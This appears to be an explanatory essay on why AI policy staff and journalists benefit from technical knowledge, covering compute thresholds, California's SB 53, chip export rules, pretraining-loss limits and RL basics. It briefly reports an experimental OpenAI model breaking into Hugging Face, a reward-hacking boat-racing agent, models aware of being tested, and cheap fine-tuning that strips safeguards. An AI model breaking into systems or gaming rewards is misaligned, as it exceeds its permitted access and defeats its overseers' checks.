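# Why people in non-technical AI policy and communication roles are advised to learn the technical details

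## What is the advice, and who gives it?

Much of the public work on artificial intelligence (AI) falls to legislative staff, officials, advocates, journalists and interviewers in non-technical roles, who neither build nor test AI systems. They often hear that they should learn, in concrete terms, how developers train the models, what computing power makes possible, and how much anyone can know about a model's inner workings. The volume of proposed legislation gives this advice some urgency. Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* (2026) reports that by June 2026, legislators in 48 US states had introduced 1,346 bills on AI that year.

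The advice mixes two separate claims. The first is that a legislature, ministry or newsroom that deals with AI should employ people with technical training. The second is that a lawyer or political scientist who works on AI should personally learn the technical details. Someone could accept either claim and reject the other. A senator with a good engineer on staff may get by knowing little, and a well-read staffer may partly make up for an engineer the office cannot afford.

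### Hiring people with technical training

Bruce Schneier, a security technologist who teaches cybersecurity policy at Harvard, made an early case for hiring technologists in two 2019 essays. One of them, *Cybersecurity for the Public Interest*, published that March, uses the long dispute over encryption as its example. Police want a way into encrypted phones and messages, but nearly all cryptographers say that any such access weakens security for everyone who uses the device. Schneier wrote that almost no policymakers discuss the issue from a technologically informed position and very few technologists understand the policy side, so the two groups talk past each other and disastrous proposals occasionally become law. His remedy was the "public-interest technologist", or policy technologist, a person trained in technology who works on public policy.

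Schneier modelled the career on public-interest law, which foundations such as Ford deliberately created in the 1960s by funding legal clinics and fellowships. By his figures, a fifth of Harvard Law School's graduates now go into public-interest work, compared with almost no computer science graduates. In November, he added in *Technology and Policymakers* that policymakers should no longer be ignorant of how machine learning works, but they don't need to become experts, because they have long handled specialised fields by relying on knowledgeable staff and colleagues they trust.

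*Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder and colleagues, 2024) supports the argument by comparing what AI rules in the European Union, the United States and China require with what research could deliver at the time. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, but for many risks no evaluation existed. President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report large training runs, but there was no way to check independently whether a company was carrying one out. Chinese rules require recommendation services to stop the spread of "negative information", although the available techniques for making a model follow chosen values were unreliable and users could get round them.

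That survey describes the situation in 2024. Researchers have since organised a field called technical AI governance around such gaps. It covers technical analysis and tools that help to design, check or enforce rules for AI. *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026), a paper for the field's second workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, sorts this work into six capacities: assessment, access, verification, security, operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring. It finds that little of the work deals with foreign policy.

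The comparison of legal texts with the research literature is stronger evidence than most in this debate because anyone can check it. But it bears on hiring only indirectly, because a ministry can't make up for a missing measurement method by employing more engineers. On staffing, Reuel and colleagues concede that there is "little empirical evidence" about how well prepared governments are. They rely instead on US graduation data from a 2017 source, in which fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government and over 65% went to the private sector.

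They also offer a case from aviation. Engineers at the US Federal Aviation Administration did not fully grasp the risks of MCAS, the flight-control software implicated in the Boeing 737 crashes, and it went through as low-risk without closer scrutiny. Limited resources and industry pressure also contributed. The case doesn't quite fit a simple argument for hiring technical people, since the people who missed the danger were engineers who lacked knowledge of one particular system.

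By 2026 the argument had become career advice. *Technical governance*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, reports far more open roles than people qualified to fill them. Even a bachelor's degree in computer science often counts for a lot in Washington. Several experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted especially valued a "bridge", someone who can explain to a senator's staffer why a model is hard to protect from theft, or what a legal limit on computing power means in practice. The guide gives no counts of vacancies or applicants, so the reported shortage is best read as the judgement of people in the field. For policy jobs, the guide ranks political and bureaucratic skill as equal in importance to technical knowledge.

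Some conservatives make the same diagnosis. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* blames a lack of staff, mandate and technical capacity for the government's failure to foresee trends such as AI's rising demand for energy.

### Learning the details oneself

Miles Brundage (2024), who then managed policy researchers at OpenAI, wrote down the advice that he was giving to newcomers several times a week. He dislikes the label "non-technical". It is ill-defined, people often apply it inaccurately to colleagues from underrepresented backgrounds, and it suggests that a person's skills are fixed. (His complaint is about labelling people; a job can still be non-technical.) He prefers to think of technical skill as a messy cluster with separate parts:

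- an intuitive sense of what the best models can do, which comes from a lot of experimenting with different systems;
- fluency in the jargon, which comes in degrees;
- mathematics;
- coding, which at the low end means typing commands to install a program, using an API (the interface through which one program calls another) and knowing a little Python;
- the lay of the land: who is working on what, which problems are easy or hard, and how much engineering they take;
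- the research literature on machine learning;
- machine-learning practice.

Brundage ranks hands-on experimenting above everything else on the list, and notes that nominally technical people are also weak in some of these areas. He expects diminishing returns in each, so a beginner gains a lot from the basics. On that view, an economist who has never called a model through an API should spend a weekend doing so before taking another statistics course. He also connects hands-on use to the timing of policy papers, which often arrive too early or too late to inform decisions. Someone without inside information can still spend more time than others finding out what current models do. He says that all of this is personal opinion and that his career has probably biased it.

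Lundblad and Allen (2026), who host a podcast on the craft of public policy, make the same advice more specific. They recommend half an hour on the command line with a chatbot as tutor, then about twenty hours of Python, with more emphasis on reading code than writing it. They also suggest running a small model on one's own computer and giving it the same prompt hundreds of times. Seeing the answers vary helps a regulator judge how much to trust a single test result. Interviewers do something similar. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, for example, prepares at length for his interviews.

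Many of the people who write the laws do not follow this advice. Otterbein, Solender and Kight (2026), in *An aging Congress attempts to regulate AI without using it*, found more than two dozen members of Congress and governors who said they had never or rarely used AI. Senator Jim Banks told them that experience helps in writing legislation. Senator Tim Kaine said that he reads a lot about AI and trusts his own judgement more, and Representative Frank Pallone said that nobody needs to take heroin to know that the law should regulate it. Pallone's comparison works for deciding whether to regulate AI, but less well for deciding how, because a drug law has to define the substance, and legislators turn to chemists for that.

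Part of the obstacle is administrative. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off from its most advanced tools* that Senate offices are allowed to use chatbots but not the more advanced tools at the centre of the safety debate. Senate staff therefore cannot fully follow Brundage's first recommendation at work.

### The reasons, and what they rest on

The best-documented reason for either claim is that a rule can miss its purpose because of a technical detail. When the US first restricted chip exports in October 2022, it set a performance threshold. Within months, as 80,000 Hours recounts, Nvidia had a chip for Chinese customers with the same underlying design and one specification altered just enough to fall under the threshold. Such cases are evidence that this can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, because writers choose them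 for the failure. It is also unclear that better-informed drafters would always have prevented the failure, since a company can redesign its products to get around many fixed thresholds.

Technical literacy should also help staff ask better questions. According to Transformer, the training programmes around Congress aim to teach staff enough to ask the right questions, doubt the answers that deserve doubt, and notice when a neutral-sounding claim is politically motivated. This benefit is plausible, but no comparison of trained and untrained staff supports it.

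Generalists also have to choose between experts. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that trains conservative policy staff, pointed out to Transformer that Nvidia has plenty of chip experts but also a commercial interest in the rules on chip sales. A generalist can spot that interest without technical knowledge, but needs some to judge whether Nvidia's engineers are right anyway, quite possibly more than a short course can give. In such cases, learning the technical details supports hiring specialists but doesn't replace it, because a generalist who notices that a point is in dispute may still need a specialist with no stake in the answer.

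Congress once employed such specialists. It created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972, and the office produced about 750 reports before Newt Gingrich's House majority shut it down in 1995. Moran (2026), in *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, wants to bring it back so that lawmakers have a source of information other than the industry. Transformer reports that company briefings have taken its place. Meta spent $26 million and Google $16.5 million on lobbying on all subjects in 2025, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. These figures don't show that technical ignorance makes legislators more receptive to lobbying, but that is a reasonable inference.

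Studying has limits here too, because nobody can learn what companies do not disclose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, finds that policymakers and the public know little about how developers build, safeguard and test most of the advanced models, and that developers sometimes withhold information to protect trade secrets. A staffer who understands the basics will know what information to ask for, but it may still take a law to get it.

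### The basic concepts

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, once summed up what policymakers need to know in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." That was in the days of GPT-3, a text model OpenAI released in 2020. The sentence is still true, but rules and news stories about AI now depend on distinctions it leaves out.

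A language model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes a number on. Training adjusts the weights, which determine what the model does. GPT-3 had about 175 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights. Because no programmer sets the weights by hand, a developer can have a complete copy of a model and still be unable to explain a particular answer.

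Training repeats a short loop, described in the Conservative AI Policy Fellowship's *AI Foundations for Policymakers* (2026), a handbook for policy staff. The model makes a prediction, and a formula called the loss function measures how wrong it was. An algorithm then works backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In pretraining, the first stage, the model predicts the next piece of text across a very large collection. To do that well, it has to pick up grammar, facts and some reasoning. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

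Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that all this requires, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of one. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens, which gives

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

Policymakers care about compute largely because of scaling laws. As developers add compute, data and parameters, prediction error falls along a smooth, predictable curve. The curve flattens, so each further reduction of the same size takes several times as much compute as the one before. A model may become able to do a particular task quite suddenly even while its prediction error declines smoothly, because prediction error is not the same as skill.

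Orders of magnitude are easy to get wrong. The fellowship's handbook gives the training compute of "early large language models" as around 10²⁶ operations (FLOP), some three hundred times what GPT-3 took. The EU's AI Act treats models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP as needing extra scrutiny. A staffer who relied on the handbook would conclude that this threshold covers models from 2020, but training GPT-3 took only about a thirtieth of the threshold amount.

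Pretraining produces a base model, and post-training shapes how that model reasons and behaves. One method is fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, such as a large collection of X-ray images. Another is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model tries things and an algorithm adjusts the weights according to a reward for the result. The reward can come from human ratings or, in mathematics and coding, from an automatic check of the answer. A badly chosen reward produces the wrong behavior. In the handbook's example, a program rewarded for points in a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, collecting a bonus, instead of finishing the race.

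Inference compute is the computing power used to run a finished model. Reasoning models use a great deal of it because they write out long intermediate steps before they answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier improvements came mostly from larger models and more pretraining, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and extra inference compute. Two models with the same training compute can therefore differ widely in capability, depending on their post-training and how long they are allowed to work on a problem.

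## Which technical details change what a law does?

Several laws, such as the EU's AI Act, use a training-compute threshold to decide which models need extra scrutiny, although compute is an imperfect guide to what a model can do. Whether a model crosses the threshold can depend on how compute is counted, which a statute may cover in half a sentence or not at all.

### Counting operations

Developers seldom publish a model's training compute, so outsiders estimate it. In symbols, the rule of thumb that gave GPT-3's figure is

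C ≈ 6ND,

where C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The six comes from the training loop. To process one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working backwards to find out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations.

GPT-3 used all its parameters for every token. Many newer models have a "mixture of experts" design, in which a small routing component sends each token through a few blocks of the network while the rest stay idle. Suppose such a model has 10¹² parameters, uses 10¹¹ of them per token, and trains on 5 × 10¹³ tokens. Its training compute is

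6 × 10¹¹ × (5 × 10¹³) = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Someone who used the total number of parameters would get 3 × 10²⁶ instead. The mistake makes no difference under the EU's AI Act, because both figures are above its threshold of 10²⁵. But the correct figure is well below California's threshold of 10²⁶ and the mistaken one is well above it, so a staffer who made the error would think that the state's rules for frontier models applied to this model.

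### What California's law counts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material modification by the developer. If the developer of the model in the example used another 8 × 10²⁵ operations on RL, the total would reach 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the model would become a frontier model.

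Some duties depend on the type of developer. A company that has trained a frontier model, or has started to, is a "frontier developer". If it and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer" and must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company must review the framework every year and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risks from its internal use of frontier models.

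Other duties apply to individual models. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident involving a frontier model, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. For models below the threshold, the law encourages incident reports but does not require them.

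A reader who knows these definitions can catch a mistake in Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*, an explainer published after the governor signed the bill in September 2025. It says that no current model met the threshold, which was "several orders of magnitude above current generation training runs". An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so "several" implies at least a hundredfold gap. But Meta had released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, and its largest version used all 405 billion parameters for each of about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, so California's threshold was less than three times the compute of a model that was more than a year old. Outside estimates put xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, at around 5 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. The explainer also says that five to eight companies currently fall under the law, which could hardly be true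 if nobody was within a factor of a hundred of training a frontier model.

Outside estimates can also be too high. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most of the Claude models the company had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that public estimates had typically been too high. A colleague clarified that the figure includes RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. This matters because SB 53 also counts RL.

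In a reply to that post, Vladimir Nesov showed how an outsider's estimate can come out too high. He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models used 650 billion parameters per token and trained on 120 tokens for each of those parameters, which gives about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. After the disclosure, he revised the guesses to 450 billion and 60, which gives about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anthropic publishes neither number, and plausible changes to both move the estimate across California's threshold.

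If a Claude model used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for it or to report a critical safety incident that involves only that model. The law may still apply to Anthropic, because Kaplan's "most" allows for larger models, and Nesov thinks that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models probably used more. One such model is enough to make a company with Anthropic's revenue a large frontier developer, which must publish a framework, but only for its frontier models. Despite the disclosure, Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers also need it for experiments and for generating training data.

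Kaplan also thinks a developer might in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10²⁶, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article. A new company that managed this would never legally count as a frontier developer, so it would escape the duties on developers as well as those on models.

Anthropic has called since June 2026 for a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers, 机器之心 reports. SB 53 includes a process for considering such changes. California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year and recommend updates, but only the legislature can adopt them, according to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The threshold also matters to other states because SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, as Ziosi's *Trust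 but Verify* (2026) notes.

### What a compute total leaves out

A lower threshold would deal with one problem, that developers now need less compute to reach a given level of capability. But in 2025, writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, described three other faults that updating the number would probably not fix.

Some training operations add more capability than others. OpenAI's o1 reasoning model scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o, the model it was probably based on. On the hardest problems in a mathematics test, the score rose from 50% to 95%. One guess is that the extra training took less than a tenth of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o, but OpenAI has not published the figure, and part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer when answering. A cleaner example is DeepSeek's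 R1-Zero, whose score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pretraining. SB 53 counts reinforcement learning operations but gives them the same weight as any others.

Developers also use compute for work that the totals often omit. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. Rules typically count only the student's training. Developers also generate artificial training text, which for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. The EU counts this kind of work, but President Biden's executive order did not, and the definition in California's SB 53 doesn't mention it. A staffer comparing the EU's threshold with California's therefore has to check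 what each total includes as well as the number itself.

A model's abilities also depend on the software around it. Writers at Epoch AI and DeepMind cite Claude Code, which gives a Claude model access to tools and makes it much better at programming without further training. A legal threshold based on training can't capture that improvement, however carefully it is drafted.

The same writers would still keep compute in the rules. Developers decide roughly how much compute to use before training begins, auditors can check the amount afterwards, and the figure can be compared across companies. The writers also expect the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing in the models that use the most compute. They think a threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look, and other tests can establish what those models can do. They also suggest regulating particular applications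 or whole organisations.

Kaplan's disclosure only partly weakens this defence. It shows that models below 10²⁶ can advance the frontier, so that number is a poor filter. But those models may still be among the ones trained with the most compute, particularly if outsiders have also overestimated other companies' totals. Ranking models by compute could remain informative even though a fixed number in a statute goes out of date.

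### Limiting pretraining loss

Lawmakers may soon need a measure for a stricter purpose, setting a cap. California's recommendations of November 2026 would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The same month, OpenAI's chief scientist recommended that developers adopt one such measure among themselves, by tracking how well models predict text after pretraining (Pachocki, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026).

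The number comes from the loss function in the training loop. The loss is the average, over all the tokens in a text the model has not seen, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It is measured in nats per token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 1.8 nats per token is a perplexity of e¹·⁸ ≈ 6, meaning that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. A better model has lower loss and perplexity.

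Pachocki published the pretraining loss of 13 OpenAI models, measured on a sample of the company's own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and about 0.156 a year after that. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.7 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). OpenAI's unreleased November model had already reached 0.732. Pachocki proposes "common limits", based on loss and other measurements, that developers would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better.

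Pretraining loss sums up a model's general ability in one number, doesn't max out as benchmarks do, and is available before RL begins. Its main weakness is that developers measure it on the pretrained model, so it doesn't reflect anything the model learns afterwards. For example, RL can make a model much better at mathematics or coding without changing its measured loss.

In reply, Kaplan used OpenAI's own models to make the point. The capability scores below come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 reports them with the losses.

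| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, on this measure, OpenAI made little progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Anyone who had used those models would know that this misdescribes what they could do.

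Comparing models from different companies is even harder, because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 1,800 nats. If one company's system splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 1.8 per token and the perplexity is 6. If the other's splits it into 1,500, the loss is 1.2 per token and the perplexity is about 3.3. Davidmanheim warns that a common limit on loss per token would make Anthropic's models look more advanced than they are, because Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes this distortion, but the companies would also have to agree on a test text. Anthropic's published loss for Fable 5.2 is 0.237 and OpenAI's for GPT-6.2 Astra is 0.761, but we can't tell from these figures which model is better.

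Kaplan also objects that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for instance by changing how it ends pretraining, because customers do not buy a model for its loss. He adds that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage developers to apply more RL to smaller models, which he considers riskier because a flaw in one reward can teach a model bad behavior. His evidence is a comparison of four Claude models in which those with stronger pretraining scored better on an automated test for misaligned behavior. He calls this evidence preliminary, and the best-scoring model was also the one most aware of being tested. He concedes that, as OpenAI found, models can do more without visible reasoning as loss falls, which makes them harder to monitor.

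Pachocki anticipated some of this. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) count four difficulties that he named himself, including comparison between companies and progress outside pretraining. They conclude that a simple limit on perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways to slow development, and that it could be part of a better scheme. Kaplan would also keep loss as an early warning and add measures of the finished model. The disagreement is therefore about how much a limit should depend on loss, and a legislator who thought "loss" meant overall ability would miss it.

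### One specification on a chip

Nvidia got round the US chip rule of October 2022 by altering one specification, because the rule joined two conditions with "and". The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance (trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) *and* could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, scoring 4,992 and exchanging data at exactly 600. The altered chip, the A800, calculated just as fast but exchanged data at 400, so the rule did not cover it.

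The second condition existed because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly pass results to one another, and a slow connection leaves them idle. But engineers can reorganise the work so that the chips exchange less data. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a later Nvidia chip with a similarly reduced connection speed.

In October 2023 the bureau dropped the condition on connection speed. Under the revised rule, a score of 4,800 is enough by itself, so the rule now covers the A800. A score of 1,600 is also enough if the chip has enough performance per square millimetre, which makes it harder to get round the rule with many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculated too slowly to reach the new limits but had fast memory, which is especially useful for running a finished model. An engineer consulted in 2022 could have pointed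 out the weakness of joining the two conditions with "and", but fixing it did not stop Nvidia from designing the H20.

### Fine-tuning and open release

The formula also matters for open release, the practice of publishing a model's weights for anyone to download. Fine-tuning the model from the first example on 10 million tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁷ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, a five-millionth of what its original training took. Someone with the weights can therefore change a model's behavior, and even remove safeguards the developer added in post-training, with far less computing power than it took to train the model. SB 53 would probably not cover that person even if the original were a frontier model, because it defines a frontier developer by the computing power the developer itself has used or intends to use.

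One policymaker reportedly changed position on open release after learning how little compute fine-tuning needs. This story is second-hand, so it is weak evidence that learning such facts changes minds. But the fact is relevant to the decision, because a policymaker who thought that modifying a model took about as much compute as training one would expect only a few large companies to be able to do it.

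## How do interviewers and journalists learn enough, and how much is enough?

Interviewers have a harder time finding out beforehand which details matter than someone drafting a compute threshold does, because a guest may bring up anything in the field. They also have only seconds to notice that an answer was vague or wrong. Patel (2026) says in *How I prep for interviews* that he spends about a week preparing for each guest.

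### Patel's preparation

To prepare for an interview with a historian or a scientist, Patel reads the guest's books and papers and writes down questions as he goes. AI interviews are harder to prepare for because many of the topics have no textbook, so he first has to work out what to read. Knowing what the AI lab Safe Superintelligence was working on would have helped him prepare to interview its co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, but finding that out was what made the interview worth doing. For a conversation with Elon Musk about data centres in orbit, he made spreadsheet models and read papers about radiators.

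Dwarkesh Patel also prepares for interviews by talking to researchers. In Mercury's *The future belongs to those who prepare like Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), he describes talking to a dozen of them and reading most of Google DeepMind's recent papers before interviewing Demis Hassabis, who heads the lab. That year, three friends also tutored him in economics, hardware and physics. He wrote in his *Dwarkesh Podcast Progress Update* that their reading lists were as valuable as the lessons.

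Patel makes flashcards to remember what he reads and uses a program that tests him on them at intervals over several years. He also writes out his own view of a subject, which forces him to fit the evidence together. He says his AI interviews became far better after he wrote an essay on whether larger models would keep improving.

Patel considers implementing an idea from scratch most valuable. Before an earlier interview with Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, he programmed a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Writing the code can reveal a step that a reader would pass over without understanding, because the program fails if that step is missing. When Patel gets stuck, he questions a chatbot. He told Every (2024), a technology publication, that this helps him find out whether he has noticed a blind spot in a guest's thinking or is just confused.

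All this is one man's account of his own habits. He says most of his preparation never comes up in the interview, and he has wondered whether reading piles of possibly relevant material is productive. He also has a computer science degree, so the same work would probably take longer for someone who has never programmed.

### How a reward changes a weight

Patel had been reading for days before his interview with Richard Sutton, a founder of RL, when he noticed that he didn't understand something as basic as how RL uses a reward to adjust each weight. In pretraining, an algorithm can work backwards from the loss to every weight, but in RL the reward comes from outside the model. If it comes from the result of a chess game, for example, the algorithm can't work backwards through the opponent.

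One answer is the policy gradient, a method that Sutton helped to develop. The model gives each possible action a probability and then picks one at random according to those probabilities. The reward may come from outside, but the probabilities depend on the weights in a way the algorithm can calculate. After each action, it changes every weight by

Δθ = α × R × ∂ log π(a)/∂θ.

Here θ is the weight, α is the step size, R is the reward, and π(a) is the probability the model gave to the action it took. The last term measures how a small change in the weight would affect the logarithm of that probability. The reward only multiplies this term, so you don't need to know how the environment produced the reward.

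The rule follows from trying to increase the average reward, which is the sum of π(a)R(a) over all possible actions. Changing a weight changes the probabilities but not the reward for a given action. The slope of π(a) equals π(a) times the slope of log π(a), so the slope of the average reward is

Σ π(a) × R(a) × ∂ log π(a)/∂θ.

This is the average of R × ∂ log π(a)/∂θ over the actions the model takes. A single attempt gives a noisy estimate, but many attempts together point in the right direction.

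Suppose a model chooses between a right and a wrong answer. A single number z, called a logit, sets the probability of the right one, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = 0, p is 0.5. If the model picks the right answer, it gets a reward of 1. The slope of log p is 1 − p = 0.5, so with a step size of 1 the logit rises to 0.5 and the probability to about 0.62. A second success would raise the probability to about 0.71. If the model picks the wrong answer, it gets a reward of 0 and nothing changes. In a real model, z depends on billions of weights, and the algorithm works backwards from z to find how to adjust each one.

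The same arithmetic explains why RL can be slow. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, even if the model wrote thousands of tokens. In the simplest version, every token in a successful answer gets the same credit, including any that were mistakes.

### What the knowledge added

This limit came up in the published transcript of *Richard Sutton* (2025). Patel asked whether temporal-difference learning, another of Sutton's methods, had enough "bandwidth" to learn everything a new employee picks up about clients and the company. In this method, the system keeps a running prediction of the final outcome. In chess, for example, capturing a piece raises the predicted chance of winning, and that rise rewards the move immediately.

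Sutton replied that the world is too big for anyone to teach a model everything in advance, which didn't answer the question. Patel tried again, asking how many bits per second a person takes in. Sutton then restated the question more clearly, suggesting Patel meant that reward seemed too small to account for all the learning. He answered that a system also learns from everything it observes. His design has four parts: a policy that chooses actions, a value function that predicts how well things will go, a perception component, and a model of what each action will lead to. That model learns mostly from observation, and reward is a small but crucial part of it.

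Understanding that a reward carries little information probably helped Patel keep asking after the first reply, and listeners got a concrete description of Sutton's alternative. But Patel needed several attempts, and the clear wording came from Sutton.

An earlier exchange went less well. Patel suggested that predicting the next token is, in a sense, "very short-horizon RL". This is partly right, because pretraining changes each weight according to the slope of a log-probability, as the policy-gradient formula does when the reward is always 1. But in pretraining the token comes from the training text, whereas in RL the model chooses it and then gets a reward for the result. Sutton objected on these grounds, saying that language models learn from training data and not from experience. Patel called the distinction mostly semantic, but it is more than that, because pretraining gives no feedback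 on what the model's own choice would have led to.

One commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site objected that Patel's interview with Sutton skipped over the fact that developers already train language models with RL. This is too strong, since Patel asked why RL on top of a language model was the wrong direction and gave olympiad mathematics as an example. Another commenter said that Patel didn't understand the subject and couldn't ask proper questions. A reader of the LessWrong post *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* blamed both men for talking past each other. Patel was thinking of science and engineering as examples of intelligence and Sutton was thinking of infants, which became clear only late in the interview. In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel (2025) said he understood Sutton's view much better than he had during the interview.

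Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents* (2026) instead criticizes Patel for presenting the technology's abilities with "wide-eyed wonder". In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its experimental models had broken into Hugging Face, an open-source AI database, and lawmakers from both parties called for investigations. The magazine writes that Patel was less interested in the legal questions and public alarm than in technical minutiae, such as how the AI agent had turned an internal system into a message board.

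This criticism is about what Patel chooses to cover, so more technical study would not answer it. He does sometimes press guests on policy. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang 'nearly lost his composure'* describes a heated argument over selling chips to China, in which Patel played devil's advocate while saying he didn't know the right answer. He is also close to the industry. In the podcast's May 2026 show notes, he disclosed that he had invested in a guest's chip company.

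### What a reporter should ask about a test

Reporters on a deadline can't spend a week on each story, but some useful technical knowledge takes only minutes to learn. For example, a model's test result depends on how much inference compute the testers allowed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a simulated hacking exercise called "The Last Ones", which would take a human expert about 20 hours. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), no model it tested could finish until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. A reporter who saw only tests capped at 10 million tokens could have accurately written that every model failed, and readers would have wrongly concluded that none could finish the exercise.

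The token budget also affects how fast AI seems to be improving. AISI estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. On a set of narrower hacking tasks, the newest models could complete tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. Over the previous year, the trend was around 60% steeper at the larger budget. But more compute doesn't always help. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI found that extra compute helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

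A claim that a model cannot do a task means little unless the report gives the test's budget and whether the score was still rising when the test stopped. A claim that it can do the task needs a similar check, because testers may have counted the best of many attempts. If each independent attempt has a 10% chance of success, 20 attempts have an 88% chance of producing at least one success. That may be enough for a hacker who can keep trying, but not for a hospital that needs the right answer the first time.

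### Do specialist reporters do better?

Medical journalism offers some evidence. In *Does It Matter Who Writes Medical News Stories?*, Wilson, Robertson and colleagues (2010) studied 1,337 stories about treatments and tests that 12 Australian outlets published between 2004 and 2009. The stories came from Media Doctor, a website that reviews medical news. Two reviewers scored each story on ten criteria, such as whether the reporter had quantified the benefits, described the harms, consulted independent experts and avoided relying heavily on a press release. The score was the percentage of applicable criteria the story met.

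Specialist health journalists, defined as those with at least ten stories on the site, averaged 59.6%, other health and science journalists 56.2%, and general reporters 44.8%. Some of the gap could reflect the outlets they worked for, so the researchers adjusted for outlet and compared each group with stories that had no byline. Specialists scored 12.5 percentage points higher than those stories, other health and science journalists 8.1 points higher, and general reporters only 0.1 points higher.

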